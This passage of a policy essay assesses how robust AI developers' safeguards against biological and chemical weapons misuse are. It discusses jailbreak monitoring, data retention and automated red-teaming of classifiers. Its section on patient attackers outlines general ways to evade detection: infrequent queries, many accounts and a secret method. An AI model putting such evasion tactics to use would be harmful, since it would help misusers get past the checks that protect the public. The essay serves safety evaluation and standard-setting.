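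Developers publish little about the real values of these quantities. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to check past conversations with classifiers too thorough to run in real time, and to retrain its safeguards quickly when it found a jailbreak. By February 2026, the company had "de-emphasized" this kind of monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. This change weakened the case for relying on detection, though searches for publicly available jailbreaks continued.

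Monitoring became more prominent again with Claude Fable 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests. If someone worked slowly for twelve weeks, Anthropic could still delete the early data before the attack ended, unless it had a reason to keep the data longer.

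There is some evidence that detection works. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted over about eight months, including some involving biological misuse. But we can't tell from these cases what share of such operations Anthropic missed.

### Patient and well-funded attackers

A careful attacker can lower the risk of detection by asking questions rarely, spreading them over many accounts and never sharing the method. If the weekly chance of detection in the example fell to 1%, the attacker would finish about 90% of the time. Money also helps, because it pays for accounts, specialists and automated attacks. When Anthropic set its safety goals in February 2026, it acknowledged that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bounties could simulate (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

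Defenders can reply that a longer project gives other people more time to find and report the same weakness, and that a routine update may break the attacker's method by accident in the meantime. A well-funded group can also hire experts, so it gains less from a chatbot than a novice does.

The point about hiring experts gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. For those models, it recommends safeguards that even such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably.

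Developers may also be able to find weaknesses first. In an October update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

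This helps developers trying to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But it also means a program could beat the best results of a long human campaign within two days, and a well-funded attacker could try to build one. Anthropic doesn't say in its update how much inside information the program used. If it used a lot, an outsider's version might be much slower.

### What frameworks and standards ask for

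Anthropic's policy doesn't set a number of red-teaming hours for its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, it recommends that developers present "a strong case" that their safeguards are difficult to circumvent reliably and sustainably. Because of the word "sustainably", a developer might still meet the standard if it detects a jailbreak and fixes it within a week.

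That recommendation is for the whole industry. For its own models, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This is imprecise because "initial" could refer to either the very restrictive prototype, which survived two months of attacks, or the system in the public demo, which lasted less than a week.

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter in that they committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together. Anthropic can still choose to hold a model back. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*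 (Eadicicco, 2026).

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard, instead requires that no known or easily found version of the leaderboard's jailbreak techniques reliably gets dangerous help from a model. A developer can meet it with defences that competitors already use. The standard is relatively easy to check because anyone with the same attacks can repeat the test, but like the leaderboard, it leaves out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI therefore treats failure as proof that a model's safeguards are weak, but does not take a pass as proof that they are strong.

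Companies' own policies provide no common measure either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective.

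Requiring a set number of red-teaming hours would be a poor solution, because a developer could meet the requirement by hiring unskilled testers, giving them too little access, or testing a version that refuses far more requests than the one it sells. GovAI instead recommends that developers report in a standard way how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs once they do, and how many harmless requests it refuses. These figures would provide several of the inputs for Clymer and colleagues' calculation.

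GovAI also recommends a separate report for each major way a company offers a model, because the safeguards may differ. If Anthropic had checked its internal uses in the same way, it might have found much sooner that its contractors' chats had no biological weapons filter.
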